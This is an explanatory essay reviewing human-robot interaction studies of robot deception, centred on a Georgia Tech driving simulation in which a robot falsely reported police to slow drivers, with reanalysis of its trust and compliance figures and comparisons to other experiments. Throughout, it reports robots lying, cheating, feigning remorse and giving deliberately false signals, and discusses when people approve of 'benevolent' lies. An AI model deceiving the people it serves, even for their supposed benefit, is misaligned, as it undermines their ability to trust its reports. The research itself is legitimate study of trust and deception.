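# Following a robot's speed advice after it has lied: trust, behaviour and over-reliance

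## The driving experiment and the terms needed to read it

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people use robots, talk to them and work beside them. Much of it examines why people trust and follow a robot's advice, and what they do once that advice turns out to be false. A small part of the field studies robots that mislead people on purpose. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, searched two scientific databases in early 2024 for experiments in which a robot deceived the participants themselves. They began with 439 records and kept 16 studies, the oldest from 2010.

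One of the 16 is a driving simulation from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), reported in a five-page conference paper, *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023). In the simulation, participants drove during a medical emergency with a robot assistant that lied to them about the police. The robot advised them to stay under the speed limit, although Esposito and colleagues' description of participants who "complied with speeding requests" could easily be misread as saying that it told them to speed.

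### The drive

Participants first filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the robot. They then read that they were rushing a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the robot assistant reported police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 mph, since otherwise the trip would take much longer. The software logged their speed as they drove. At the end of the road, they learned that there had been no police. The software then randomly picked one of five replies for the robot to give. The replies differed in whether the robot apologised and whether it admitted the deception. Finally, participants filled in a second trust questionnaire.

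In the story participants read, obeying the robot and driving at 20 mph meant the friend might die on the way, while ignoring it meant risking a police stop. The paper's subtitle calls the scenario "high-stakes", but participants faced neither risk in reality. It is hard to say whether this made them more or less likely to speed. Some people who would race to save a real friend may not bother in a simulation, while others may speed more freely because no officer can fine them.

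The experiment had 341 participants online and 20 in person. Esposito and colleagues report that the in-person participants were 19 years old on average and mostly women, while the online participants averaged 36 and were mostly men. Any difference between the groups' results could therefore come from age or sex as easily as from the setting. The in-person group also had only about four people for each of the five replies, which is too few to compare one reply with another.

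Rogers and colleagues had 100 people drive online without a robot, to see how fast people go when nothing has warned them of police. Esposito and colleagues give 341 as the online sample and call the drive without a robot a "baseline study", which leaves it unclear whether the 341 include these 100. If they do, 241 people drove online with the robot, or about 48 for each reply. If they don't, there were about 68 for each reply. The study could address the same questions either way, but its comparisons between replies would be less reliable with the smaller groups.

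The group without a robot is also a limited comparison, because it had no police report either. A difference between the two groups shows how a police warning from a robot affects people's speed, but not whether the same warning on a roadside sign would have had as much effect.

### What the order of events allows

During the drive, nobody knew that the robot's report was false, including the drivers who stayed under 20 mph. A truthful robot would have given the same warning, and drivers would have had the same reasons to slow down or not. Their speeds therefore show how people in a hurry respond to a warning they cannot check, not their response to a robot they know has lied to them.

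The first trust questionnaire measured what people expected of a robot that had not yet told them anything, and the second measured what they thought after the drive, the revelation and the reply. The change between the two therefore can't be attributed to any one of these events. Because replies were randomly assigned, if people who received one reply gave lower ratings than people who received another, the reply is the likely cause. But every driver with a robot received the same false report. No group heard a warning that proved true, and no group learned that a sensor had failed, so the experiment can't show how much of any fall in trust came from the lie itself and how much from the advice being wrong.

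Participants did not drive again, which is the study's most important gap on the question of whether people keep following a robot that has deceived them. A person whose trust rating dropped might ignore the next police warning, or might slow down again because a real speed trap would be worse than losing a few seconds. The 2023 study has no measurement that could distinguish these reactions. Drivers followed the robot's advice before they gave the second trust rating, so the two results don't show that they kept obeying a robot they distrusted. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, a doctoral dissertation (Rogers, 2024), later examined the aftermath of deception and how people deal with deceptive agents over time.

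### Lies and errors

Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. People dispute whether a robot can do anything deliberately, so for a robot the word covers false output that its design or its designers intended. A lie is deception by a statement, and in the drive the lie is the report of police ahead. An error is a false statement or wrong action that nobody intended. If a faulty sensor had mistaken a parked van for a patrol car, the same report would have been an error.

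The philosophical definition of lying is much the same. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it, so someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith is not lying. A lie does not have to be believed, so the robot lied even to a driver who guessed that the road was clear and sped up. This matters for the speed record because speed is a poor guide to belief. A driver may believe the report of police and speed anyway, or doubt it and keep to the limit out of habit.

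The traditional account of lying requires a speaker with beliefs and intentions, so, read strictly, it does not easily fit a robot. It does allow people to lie to one another through a machine, as when someone enters false answers at a cash machine. On that reading, Rogers and colleagues, who built the false report into the drive, lied to their participants through the robot. Esposito and colleagues similarly regard a robot as an instrument of deception and hold its developers responsible. In ordinary speech, however, people use the word more loosely. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, found that they call a robot's lie a lie about as readily as they do a human's. "The robot lied" is therefore a fair description of the drive, as long as it is not taken to settle who is to blame.

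Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, and argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody meant it to. By that definition, the faulty sensor and the planned falsehood both deceive the driver. This wider definition suits their purpose of judging robots by the harm they do. But in the driving study, it would hide one thing the experiment varied, which is whether the robot's reply admits an intention to deceive or leaves the driver to guess.

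### A lie about the road

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher proposes that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and doing so serves a further end of the robot or a third party. The signal can be a statement, a gesture or a feature of the robot's appearance. Danaher sorts these deceptions by what the false signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, and hidden state deception conceals one that it has.

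*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) presents a short story for each type of deception. For external state deception, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years earlier. For hidden state deception, a housekeeping robot secretly films a guest in a holiday home. For superficial state deception, a robot in a shop complains that it will feel sore after lifting a couch, though it can feel nothing.

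The robot's false report of police ahead is external state deception, because it is a claim about the road. One of the five replies adds a second type of deception. The robot apologises with a show of emotion, which Esposito and colleagues count as a false statement about its own state. Participants who received that reply had therefore encountered both the lie about the police and the feigned remorse before they gave their second trust rating.

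It is less clear what further purpose the police report served. Esposito and colleagues class it as neither helping nor harming either the robot or the driver. Yet in one of the replies, the robot says it lied to keep an upset driver from driving recklessly, which would make it a lie for the driver's benefit. Outside the story, the lie served the researchers, who wanted to study trust. Danaher recommends asking of any robot deception whose motives the signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man courts a woman through letters that another man signs. The drivers had no reason to ask this question until they had arrived.

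Danaher finds external state deception the least puzzling of his types, because he thinks a robot may tell such a lie in the same circumstances as a person. The human counterpart here would be a passenger who invents a speed trap to calm a panicking driver, and people will disagree about whether that is justified. In a study by Rosero and colleagues, 498 participants each read one of three stories, and they generally approved of the external state deception and disapproved of the other two types. Their approval can't safely be applied to the driving study, because the robot in the story spared a patient grief, while the Georgia Tech robot slowed down someone with a dying friend in the car. The three stories also differ in setting and stakes, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the type of deception.

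### Trust, compliance and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that the robot will help them when they are uncertain and have something to lose. For example, a driver trusts the assistant if they expect it to warn them of real hazards and only real ones. A trust rating is a questionnaire score that researchers use as a measure of trust. Rogers and colleagues used the Trust Perception Scale-HRI.

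A trust rating can drop for more than one reason. Esterwood and Robert, who study how robots can regain trust after mistakes, divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (concern for the person who trusts) and integrity (honesty). A sensor fault would count against the robot's ability. The false police report counts against its integrity, but possibly not its benevolence if the driver comes to think the robot was trying to keep them safe. Two people can therefore give the same low rating but expect different things from the robot's next warning.

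A trust violation is an error, a broken promise or a deception that gives a person reason to trust the robot less. In the driving study, the driver can notice the violation only at the hospital. Trust repair is anything the robot then says or does to regain trust. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reports that it usually takes the form of an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The five replies in the driving study include apologies and an explanation but no promise, so the robot never told drivers what to expect of it in future.

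Compliance means doing what the robot advises when one is free to refuse, whatever the reason. A driver who holds the car at 18 mph after the warning complies, whether they believed the robot, feared a fine or thought the experimenters wanted them to obey.

Reliance is narrower than compliance. A person relies on the robot when, without its advice, they would have chosen differently or checked for themselves. The driver at 18 mph relies on the robot if they would otherwise have raced to the hospital. If they never exceed a speed limit, they comply without relying. We can't tell which is true from one driver's speed, because nobody drove the road both with and without the warning. However, the speeds of the 100 people who drove without a robot give an estimate of how many drivers would have stayed under 20 mph anyway. Any additional slow driving in the robot group is a rough measure of that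 group's reliance on the warning. The estimate holds only for online drivers, because the 20 people who took part in person had no comparison group.

Over-reliance means relying on the robot more than its reliability, as far as the person could know it, warrants. Slowing down on the empty road does not by itself make a driver over-reliant, because the drivers did not know the road was empty and had no record of earlier lies to go on. Esposito and colleagues mention "over-trust" as a result of badly calibrated trust, a related idea that concerns attitude rather than behaviour. A clear case of over-reliance would be a driver who has already reached the hospital once, has learned that the robot invented the police, and on the way home slows down at the same robot's next report of police without looking at the road.

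## How many drivers obeyed before they knew of the lie

Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of the in-person participants in the driving study (9 of 20) followed the robot's advice before they knew of the lie, as did 31% of the online participants. Of the people who drove online without a robot, apparently 11% stayed under the limit. The robot's warning therefore seems to have slowed some drivers down, but more than two thirds of the online drivers who received it sped anyway.

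### What the 11% refers to

The 11% is uncertain because the manuscript of Esposito and colleagues' review reports the opposite, that without a robot "only 11% exceeded speed limits". If that were right, 89% of drivers would have kept to the limit without a warning about police and only 31% after a robot's warning, so the warning would have made more people speed. Esposito and colleagues draw no such conclusion, and they list the study as one in which a robot's lie increased compliance.

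The misleading phrase "speeding requests" comes from the same passage and probably explains the contradiction. The robot asked drivers not to speed, so the 31% and the 11% both refer to people who kept to the limit. If it had asked them to speed, as the phrase suggests, the drivers who complied would be the ones who sped, and the natural comparison would be with the share who sped without a robot.

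Georgia Tech's news release about the study also fits this reading. The university said participants were 3.5 times more likely not to speed when a robot advised them, which is impossible if 89% of people kept to the limit without a robot. It would also be odd if only 11% of drivers sped to save a dying friend on an apparently clear road, when 69% did so after hearing that police were ahead.

### "3.5 times more likely"

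The university's figure doesn't match the percentages, even with the 11% the right way round. Dividing 31 by 11 gives 2.8, so drivers with a robot were 2.8 times as likely to stay under the limit as drivers without one. Rounding can't account for the gap, because even true shares of 31.5% and 10.5% would give a ratio of only 3.

The figure is probably an odds ratio. The odds of something are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. Out of every 100 online drivers with a robot, 31 kept to the limit and 69 sped, so the odds of keeping to it were 31/69, or about 0.45. Without a robot, they were 11/89, or about 0.12. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.6. Both percentages may be rounded, so the exact value could be between about 3.4 and 3.9, which includes 3.5.

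The study's methods make it more likely that the 3.5 is an odds ratio. Esposito and colleagues list Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groups differ in how often something happens, and the statistical software R reports an odds ratio with that test. Averaging the 45% and the 31% and dividing by 11% also gives about 3.5, but few researchers would do this because it gives 20 people in a laboratory the same weight as hundreds online.

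An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean "times more likely". It is close to the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes common. If 90% of one group and 60% of another wore seat belts, the first group would be 1.5 times as likely to wear them, but the odds ratio would be 6. The gap is smaller in the driving study but still misleading. Someone who knew that 11% of drivers kept to the limit without a robot, and was told that a robot made this 3.5 times more likely, would expect 38% or 39% to have obeyed, when 31% did.

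About 20 more drivers in every 100 kept to the limit when the robot warned them, which gives a rough idea of how many relied on it. Of the 31 who complied, about 11 would probably have driven slowly anyway. The warning slowed about 20 of the 89 who would otherwise have sped, or somewhat more than a fifth. Both estimates assume that the warning didn't provoke anyone into driving faster.

### How firm the figures are

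The table gives a 95% interval for each group, roughly the range of true shares that fit the result in a sample of that size. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook method for small groups. The interval for online drivers with a robot uses the smaller of the two possible group sizes, 241. Using 341 would narrow it by only about one percentage point at each end.

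| Group | Drivers | Kept under the limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, with robot | 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Online, with robot | 241 or 341 | 31% | 25% to 37% |
| Online, without robot | 100 | 11% | 6% to 19% |

The in-person result is compatible with the robot swaying anywhere from a quarter to two thirds of people. If three of the nine compliant drivers had sped up instead, the share who obeyed would have been 30%, almost the same as online. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, though it's also possible, as Esposito and colleagues suggest, that people in the two settings differed in how much they trusted the robot or how much authority they saw in it. The groups also differed in ethnicity, which would make even a much larger gap harder to interpret.

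The online comparison gives much stronger evidence. The difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 11 to 28 points, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The size of the warning's effect is less certain. Only 100 drivers had no robot, so the estimated odds ratio of 3.5 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anything from 1.8 to about 7.

These intervals only allow for chance, though. The comparison also assumes the two online groups were alike before they started driving. Random assignment would make that likely, but if Rogers and colleagues recruited the baseline drivers separately, perhaps in a different week or with a different advertisement, the groups may have differed from the start. Esposito and colleagues don't report how people came to be in each group.

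Sorting drivers into those who complied and those who didn't also loses a lot of information. A driver who would have driven at 60 mph but slowed to 30 after the warning counts as having ignored it, just like a driver who didn't slow down at all. The share who complied could therefore understate how many people the robot influenced. Since the software logged speeds throughout the drive, comparing average speeds, or speeds just before and after the warning, would show whether this happened.

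### The missing control group

Even if the two online groups were alike and the warning led another 20 drivers in every 100 to keep to the limit, we couldn't tell whether it mattered that the warning came from a robot, because the comparison group had no warning from any source. Some people may have slowed down simply because the advice reminded them of the limit.

To isolate the robot's effect, researchers would need to give other groups the same warning, in the same words and at the same point on the road, from another source, most simply a roadside sign. If 31% of drivers kept to the limit after reading the sign, the robot would have added nothing. If only 15% did, the warning would account for 4 of the 20 points and the robot for the other 16. Testing a navigation app with a recorded voice would help show whether any talking machine would have the same effect as a robot.

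The most interesting comparison would be with a human passenger, because it would show whether people defer to a robot more than to a person. It would also be the hardest to run, because a passenger could make someone drive faster just by being there, even if the passenger's warning slowed them down. *The robot made me do it* (2020) describes research in which people took more risks on a test when their peers were in the room. The experiment would therefore need another group with a silent passenger. It would also need a group with a silent robot, since the existing baseline had no robot in the car.

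Earlier research doesn't settle whether people would give a robot's warning more weight. *The robot made me do it* also summarises experiments on whether people go along with a group of robots that all give the same wrong answer. In one, participants conformed to other people but not to robots. In others, people did conform to robots, or young children did while adults resisted. These experiments test whether people will give up their own judgement under social pressure, but the drivers had no view of the road ahead that could contradict the robot.

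A study of feedback comes closer to the comparison that the driving experiment lacks. Esposito and colleagues report that Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin (2016) gave 34 people, aged 69 on average, positive feedback on a task regardless of how well they had done. The feedback came from either a robot or a monitor. Participants found the robot's feedback more noticeable, helpful and trustworthy than the monitor's. So the messenger can affect how people judge a message, but someone who rates a robot's praise highly may still not slow down when it warns of police.

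Adding the missing groups would take many more drivers, because the robot alone is likely to have a smaller effect than the robot and the warning together, and smaller differences require larger samples. If a sign persuaded 21% of drivers and the robot 31%, an experiment would need about 300 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why the drivers slowed down

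Esposito and colleagues report that the in-person participants who complied said they did so because they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. This is a sensible reason, since a driver can only see the road as far as the next bend, while an assistant built into a car might receive reports from other vehicles. If people slowed down because they assumed the robot had information they lacked, they were relying on it in the sense defined earlier.

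The explanation that the robot knew more than the drivers did is limited evidence, because it comes from at most nine people, who gave it after the drive. If they had already learned that there were no police, it may have been partly an excuse for driving slowly while their friend was dying. Drivers could also think that a road sign or an app knew more about the traffic than they did, so the explanation doesn't show that they deferred to the robot because it was a robot.

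Fear of a police stop is a strong rival explanation. The robot gave drivers this reason for staying under 20 mph, and people can act on it even if they doubt the robot. In an invented example, the hospital is two miles away, so the drive takes six minutes at 20 mph and three at 40 mph. If a police stop adds ten minutes, speeding saves three minutes when the road is clear but loses seven when it isn't. A driver who only wants to arrive as soon as possible should therefore slow down if they think the chance of being stopped is above 30%. With these figures, a driver who thinks the robot is probably wrong could still have good reason to follow its advice.

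This calculation changes if the driver expects an officer to wave an emergency through or escort the car to hospital, or if they care about a fine as well as the delay. Rogers and colleagues could have separated some of these motives by asking people, before the truth came out, how likely they thought it was that police were ahead. Those who were nearly certain would have believed the robot, while those who slowed down despite giving a low estimate would have been guarding against the risk of being stopped.

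Habit and respect for the law probably explain why about 11 in 100 online drivers kept to the limit without any warning. Both online groups should include such people, so habit alone can't account for the additional 20 in the warned group. However, a warning might work by reminding people of a law they generally respect but were about to break. In that case, drivers' attitudes to speeding would matter more than their opinions of the robot.

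It's harder to judge the role of habit in person, because nobody in that setting drove without a robot. Nine of the 20 people kept to the limit, perhaps because the robot persuaded them, or because young volunteers in a university experiment drive carefully when researchers may be watching. They may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to follow instructions. People at home have less reason to worry about what researchers see or want, which could help explain why fewer of them complied, if the difference between the groups is real.

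### What a simulated drive can show

The lack of real risks probably affected how many people sped in every group. Someone who treats the simulation as a game may speed because that's what people do in driving games. Someone taking part at home also has a real reason to hurry, because driving at 20 mph takes up more of their own time.

These influences make the individual percentages less reliable than the difference between them. If boredom makes people speed, it should do so with or without a robot, and the drivers who heard the warning were still more likely to keep to the limit. But the difference might be larger or smaller on a real road. No officer could stop the car in the experiment, so a police warning might slow down more people on a real road. It might also slow down fewer, because a driver with a dying friend beside them might not care about the police.

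Some evidence suggests that a realistic emergency changes how people treat a robot's advice. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces an account of another Georgia Tech experiment. A robot guided volunteers to a conference room, in some cases badly, and then directed them to an exit during a staged emergency. All of them followed it, however poorly it had performed. The researchers suspected that time pressure had made the robot an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

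Urgency encouraged the volunteers in the staged emergency to obey the robot, because they had every reason to think that following it would get them out of the building. For the drivers, urgency was a reason to speed, while the Georgia Tech assistant was asking them to slow down. A more convincing emergency could make drivers more inclined to listen to the assistant but also less willing to lose time by following its advice, so we can't infer from the staged emergency that more than 31% of people would obey it in a real car.

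## Whether drivers understood that the robot had lied

When participants in the driving study learned that there were no police, they did not know why the robot had reported police. The robot might have lied, or its sensors might have failed. The report might also have been true when the robot made it, if a patrol car had driven off before the participants arrived. The reason matters because an error and a lie give drivers different grounds for doubting the robot's next warning.

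### What an error and a lie each predict

An error is evidence about the robot's competence. A driver who thinks the robot mistook a parked van for a patrol car has reason to doubt its next report of police, especially on a street full of parked vans, but little reason to doubt its directions to the hospital. The driver could reasonably trust its police reports again once someone had fixed the sensor.

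A lie involves an intention to deceive, which people may attribute to the robot or to its designers. If the assistant invented the police to slow down an upset driver, its sensors may work perfectly. The driver should be wary of any warning that would slow them down, including reports of ice or an accident, but may have little reason to doubt the assistant when they are calm and in no hurry.

A good track record also counts for less after a lie than after a mistake. If an assistant has been right about police nine times out of ten, a driver who blames the one false report on a faulty sensor may sensibly keep slowing down when it reports police. But if the false report was a lie, the nine accurate ones show only that the robot can detect police, not that it will tell the truth when a lie would be useful.

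Some evidence suggests that people separate a robot's competence from its intentions. Esposito and colleagues describe an experiment by Luc Wijnen, Joost Coenen and Beata Grzyb (2017), in which a robot denied its own mistake and blamed the person working with it. Participants then rated the robot as less trustworthy, kind and responsible, but their ratings of its intelligence didn't change significantly. With only 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in perceived intelligence. Zhang (2021) collected 743 observations online about technical failures in robots and found complications in how people divide a machine's failures between competence and integrity. The distinction therefore helps in working out what a driver ought to expect, but real drivers may not apply it neatly.

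If drivers know only that a report was false, an error is usually the better guess, because machines go wrong far more often than designers program them to lie. Suppose an assistant falsely reports police on one drive in 50 because of a fault, and on one in 5,000 because its designers made it lie. A driver who learns that a report was false should then think an error 100 times more likely than a lie. But if the assistant lies only in medical emergencies, and these make up one drive in 100, it lies on one emergency drive in 50, which is as often as it makes an error. A driver in an emergency should then think a lie and an error equally likely.

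A driver could therefore suspect a lie without hearing a confession if they noticed how convenient the false report was and guessed that the assistant had some reason to slow them down.

### The five replies

The robot's reply gave some drivers more to go on. The table shows what Rogers and colleagues put into each of the five.

| Reply | Apologised | Admitted the lie | Also included |
|---|---|---|---|
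| No apology | No | No | Nothing |
| Bare apology | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Basic apology | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Emotional apology | Yes | Yes | A show of remorse |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | The reason for the lie |

Trust ratings fell after all five replies, both online and in person. The online group was large enough to compare the replies, and there the size of the fall depended on which reply people received. According to Georgia Tech's news release, trust fell least when the robot said only that it was sorry. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the explanation limited the fall most.

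Esposito and colleagues seem to report the opposite result for the bare apology. They write that it led to a "significantly lower trust level" than the other replies. But their table of findings lists a lower change in trust after the bare apology, not a lower level. If one group's average rating falls from 70 to 60 and another's from 70 to 50, the first group has the lower change but ends with higher trust.

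The table could still show a larger loss if the researchers subtracted the first rating from the second, because a fall of 20 would then count as −20, which is lower than −10. However, according to the news release, the bare apology outperformed the other replies, and the researchers' explanation of the result only makes sense if it did. The review's text therefore probably misreports a smaller loss of trust as a lower level of trust.

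Esposito and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's change in trust from lowest to highest and checks whether the ranks differ between groups by more than chance would explain. They then used Dunn's test to find which pairs of groups differed. These tests can show that the bare apology did better than other replies, but not by how much. The researchers give no trust scores, so the advantage could be small.

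The explanation's lead over the other admissions may be real, but it is less certain because the study was small. Esposito and colleagues mention a significant lead only over the bare apology. With 48 to 68 people for each reply, a comparison of two replies would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The five replies also make ten pairs, so each comparison needs stronger evidence.

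### What the bare apology's success implies

Rogers and colleagues think the bare apology did best because people assume a robot's false statement is a malfunction unless told otherwise. On this account, drivers who heard only "I'm sorry" thought the robot was apologising for a fault, while those who heard it admit to deceiving them could no longer think so and trusted it less.

The comparison between the bare apology and the basic apology supports part of this account. The two replies differ only in whether the robot admits the lie, and drivers lost more trust in the robot when it did. If every driver had already been sure that it had lied, they would have learned nothing new from the admission, so at least some were probably unsure.

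But drivers who hadn't concluded that the robot lied didn't necessarily believe that it had malfunctioned. Some may have been undecided, or have thought that the police had left. Others may have suspected a lie but given the robot the benefit of the doubt until it confessed. An admission would lower trust in all of these cases. It might even lower trust among drivers who had already guessed the truth, by reminding them of the deception just before they filled in the questionnaire.

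Like the bare apology, the reply with no apology left drivers free to assume a malfunction, yet it did significantly worse. Assuming a malfunction is therefore not enough to protect trust, and the apology must have helped too. Possibly, apologising gains about as much trust as admitting the lie loses, which would explain why a robot that did both ended up with roughly the same trust as one that did neither. The study could not test this because it did not include a reply in which the robot admits the lie without apologising.

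The most direct way to find out what drivers believed would have been to ask them, before the robot replied, why they thought it had reported police. Esposito and colleagues list speed and trust ratings as the study's outcomes, and neither can show whether a driver blamed a sensor or suspected a lie.

### Cheating by word and by gesture

An older experiment did ask people to describe what a deceptive robot had done. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues had university students play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. Hart describes three versions of the game in his teaching slides. In the first, Nico played fairly. In the second, it announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. In the third, it made these false claims and also changed its hand to the winning symbol.

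Esposito and colleagues report that the researchers then asked the 73 students whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual. They also counted active and passive verbs in the answers, taking active verbs to imply that the robot acted on purpose. Students who had seen Nico change its hand generally called it cheating and used active verbs. Those who had only heard it announce the wrong result more often described a mistake, such as a design flaw or a failure to recognise their hand, and used passive verbs.

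This fits the idea that people often take a robot's false statement for an error, and a false report of police is much more like the wrong announcement than the changed hand. But another, simpler explanation for the students' reactions is that the two kinds of cheating gave them different evidence. A robot that can't see properly will sometimes announce the wrong winner, but it is much harder to think of a fault that would make its hand change to the winning symbol just after the student has revealed theirs.

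All three false announcements favoured the robot, which was a clue that it had lied. If the announcements were mistakes, equally likely to favour either player, all three would favour the robot one time in eight, so the pattern is suspicious but far from conclusive. The drivers had even less evidence, because they heard only one false report and the robot gained nothing obvious from it.

The students also judged Nico's character more harshly when they had seen it change its hand than when it had only announced the wrong result, although in both versions it claimed victories it hadn't earned. This is what one would expect if people blame a robot for cheating but not for a fault, and it supports the idea that a bare apology protects trust by leaving open the possibility of a fault. But the changed hand was also more conspicuous than a wrong announcement, and may have annoyed people more for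 that reason.

Other experiments on movement had similar results. Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito (2010) had a robot move slowly at first and then suddenly speed up, and the 20 participants felt more outwitted afterwards. In a study by Anca Dragan and colleagues (2015), 12 people saw a robot reach for an object along a path that disguised its target, and rated it as more of an adversary. Both samples are small, but in each study people saw the robot's movement as a kind of strategy without the robot admitting to it.

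People can also notice something wrong with what a robot says without realising it is lying. Marynel Vázquez and colleagues (2011) had 24 students play a fast-reaction game in which a robot announced the winner of each round. In some games, it secretly favoured whoever had lost most. Many students couldn't tell the honest and dishonest games apart. After the dishonest games, students who were more suspicious tended to agree more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning.

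Some people may even think that a machine can't deceive. Katie Winkle and colleagues (2021) studied exercise robots that claimed to have feelings or preferences. Participants who didn't consider such a robot deceptive often said this was because it was a machine. However, someone who thinks a robot's pretended feelings are harmless may still call its false report of police a lie. Kneer found that people apply the word "lie" to robots about as readily as to humans, which suggests that many readily accept that a machine can deceive.

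### A robot that celebrated the loss

More recent evidence shows that people can suspect deception after one piece of bad advice. In *Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 48 people played a gambling game for chocolate coins with two robots that looked like desk lamps and couldn't speak. Players had to find the ace among three shuffled cards. A "Dealer" robot competed against them, while an "Advisor" robot pressed a button to show which card it recommended.

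For half the players, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right nine times and then recommended the wrong card in a final double-or-nothing round, so they lost everything they had won. Both robots then turned to each other and made the same cheerful movement the Advisor had made when the player won.

The researchers deliberately didn't ask players whether the robots had colluded, which left players free to call the wrong recommendation an error. In interviews, 18 of the 24 players who had received the bad advice brought up the robots' intentions. Of these, 16 said that the Advisor had worked with the Dealer to deceive them, and the other two called the bad advice a mistake. So at least two thirds of the group believed they had been deceived, although no one had admitted it to them.

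This result contradicts the strong claim that people must be told about a robot's deception before they recognise it. But it doesn't show that the drivers recognised the deception, because the card game gave people several clues that the drive lacked. The Dealer profited from the players' loss, the false advice came when the stakes were highest, and the Advisor celebrated. With similar clues in the drive, far fewer people would have blamed a sensor.

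The celebration also makes it hard to tell how much the bad advice mattered on its own. Heimann Saadon and colleagues had no group in which the Advisor gave the wrong answer and then looked disappointed, its usual reaction when a player ignored its advice and lost. If most people in such a group had called the advice a mistake, we could be confident that people inferred deception from the robot's reaction.

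Players who received the bad advice rated the Advisor as less warm and less competent than the other players did. The difference in warmth is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. The difference in competence is more convincing, and doesn't fit the idea that a lie damages only a robot's perceived intentions. The researchers suggest that players felt so betrayed that they couldn't credit the robot with any ability. Players may also have thought that an adviser that loses all their coins isn't good at its job, whatever its motives.

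The players' distrust extended beyond the two robots. Of the 20 in the deceived group who talked about robots in general, 15 were negative, compared with one of 22 in the other group. One player said they would remember next time that they "might get played". A lie may convince someone that robots in general are willing to deceive them, whereas an error caused by a faulty sensor is a reason to distrust only one car, or perhaps one model. However, the deceived players had also just lost all their winnings, and the researchers point out that the effect may have been temporary.

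### Warning people in advance

The claim that people don't expect robots to lie describes people in or before 2023, and expectations can change. Researchers can study the effect of such a change by warning some participants that a machine may give false information. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) did this in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI*, using displays on the outside of self-driving cars that tell other road users what the car is about to do.

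In virtual reality, twenty-four licensed drivers had to turn left across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. A red arrow on the car meant that it would go first, and a green arrow meant that it would give way. Each driver completed the turn once with no display on the car, once with a display that was always truthful, and once with a display that followed a rule that sometimes called for a false signal. For example, the car could signal that it would go first but then give way, if the researchers' model predicted that this would make the turn safer.

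Half the drivers heard beforehand that the display might show false information. Afterwards, all the drivers rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10.

| Drivers | Always truthful display | Sometimes deceptive display |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Warned | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The warning changed the average rating by about three points even when every signal was true. With 12 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1.7 to 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. False signals seem to have had a much smaller effect, lowering the average rating by only 0.2 points among unwarned drivers and 0.6 among warned ones.

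Liu and colleagues take this to mean that people are unlikely to notice when a car deceives them. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because some of the drivers in virtual reality may have seen few false signals or none. When the researchers applied their model to 484 left turns filmed at a junction in Shanghai, they found that deception would have succeeded and improved safety in only 40 of them (about 8%).

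The warning also affected how people drove. When the self-driving car had a display, the two cars took longer to clear the junction if the driver had been warned than if they hadn't. They also took longer than when the car had no display. But with the truthful display, warned drivers left a larger gap between their car and the self-driving one, which made a collision less likely.

The high ratings from unwarned drivers support the idea that people treat a machine's signals as honest by default. A short warning was enough to change this. If news stories or personal experience have the same effect, a bare apology might protect trust less well than it did in 2023, because more drivers would already suspect a lie.

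However, the study can't show whether people react differently to possible lies and possible errors. The warning was that the display might give false information, which a driver could easily take to mean it was unreliable. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to tell one group that the display might malfunction and another that it might deceive them. Some drivers may also have given lower ratings because the warning suggested the researchers expected them to.

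### Which lies people approve of

People don't always condemn a robot when they recognise that it has lied. The 498 participants in the experiment by Rosero and colleagues knew what each robot had done because they had read a story describing it. In the story about the woman with Alzheimer's disease, they could not mistake the robot's answer for an error, because they read that the robot knows her husband is dead, that the truth could cause her pain, and that she will probably repeat the question if the robot ignores it.

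Each participant said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100, and rated their approval from −100 to +100. They rated the housekeeping robot's secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least. They rated the care robot's lie and the shop robot's complaint about feeling sore as about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the lie.

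Whether people approve of a robot's behaviour therefore doesn't depend only on how deceptive they find it. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people weigh honesty against other norms, and accept a deception if it serves one that matters more. The care robot's lie serves such a norm, while the shop robot's complaint only leads a concerned colleague to ask another employee to carry the couch instead.

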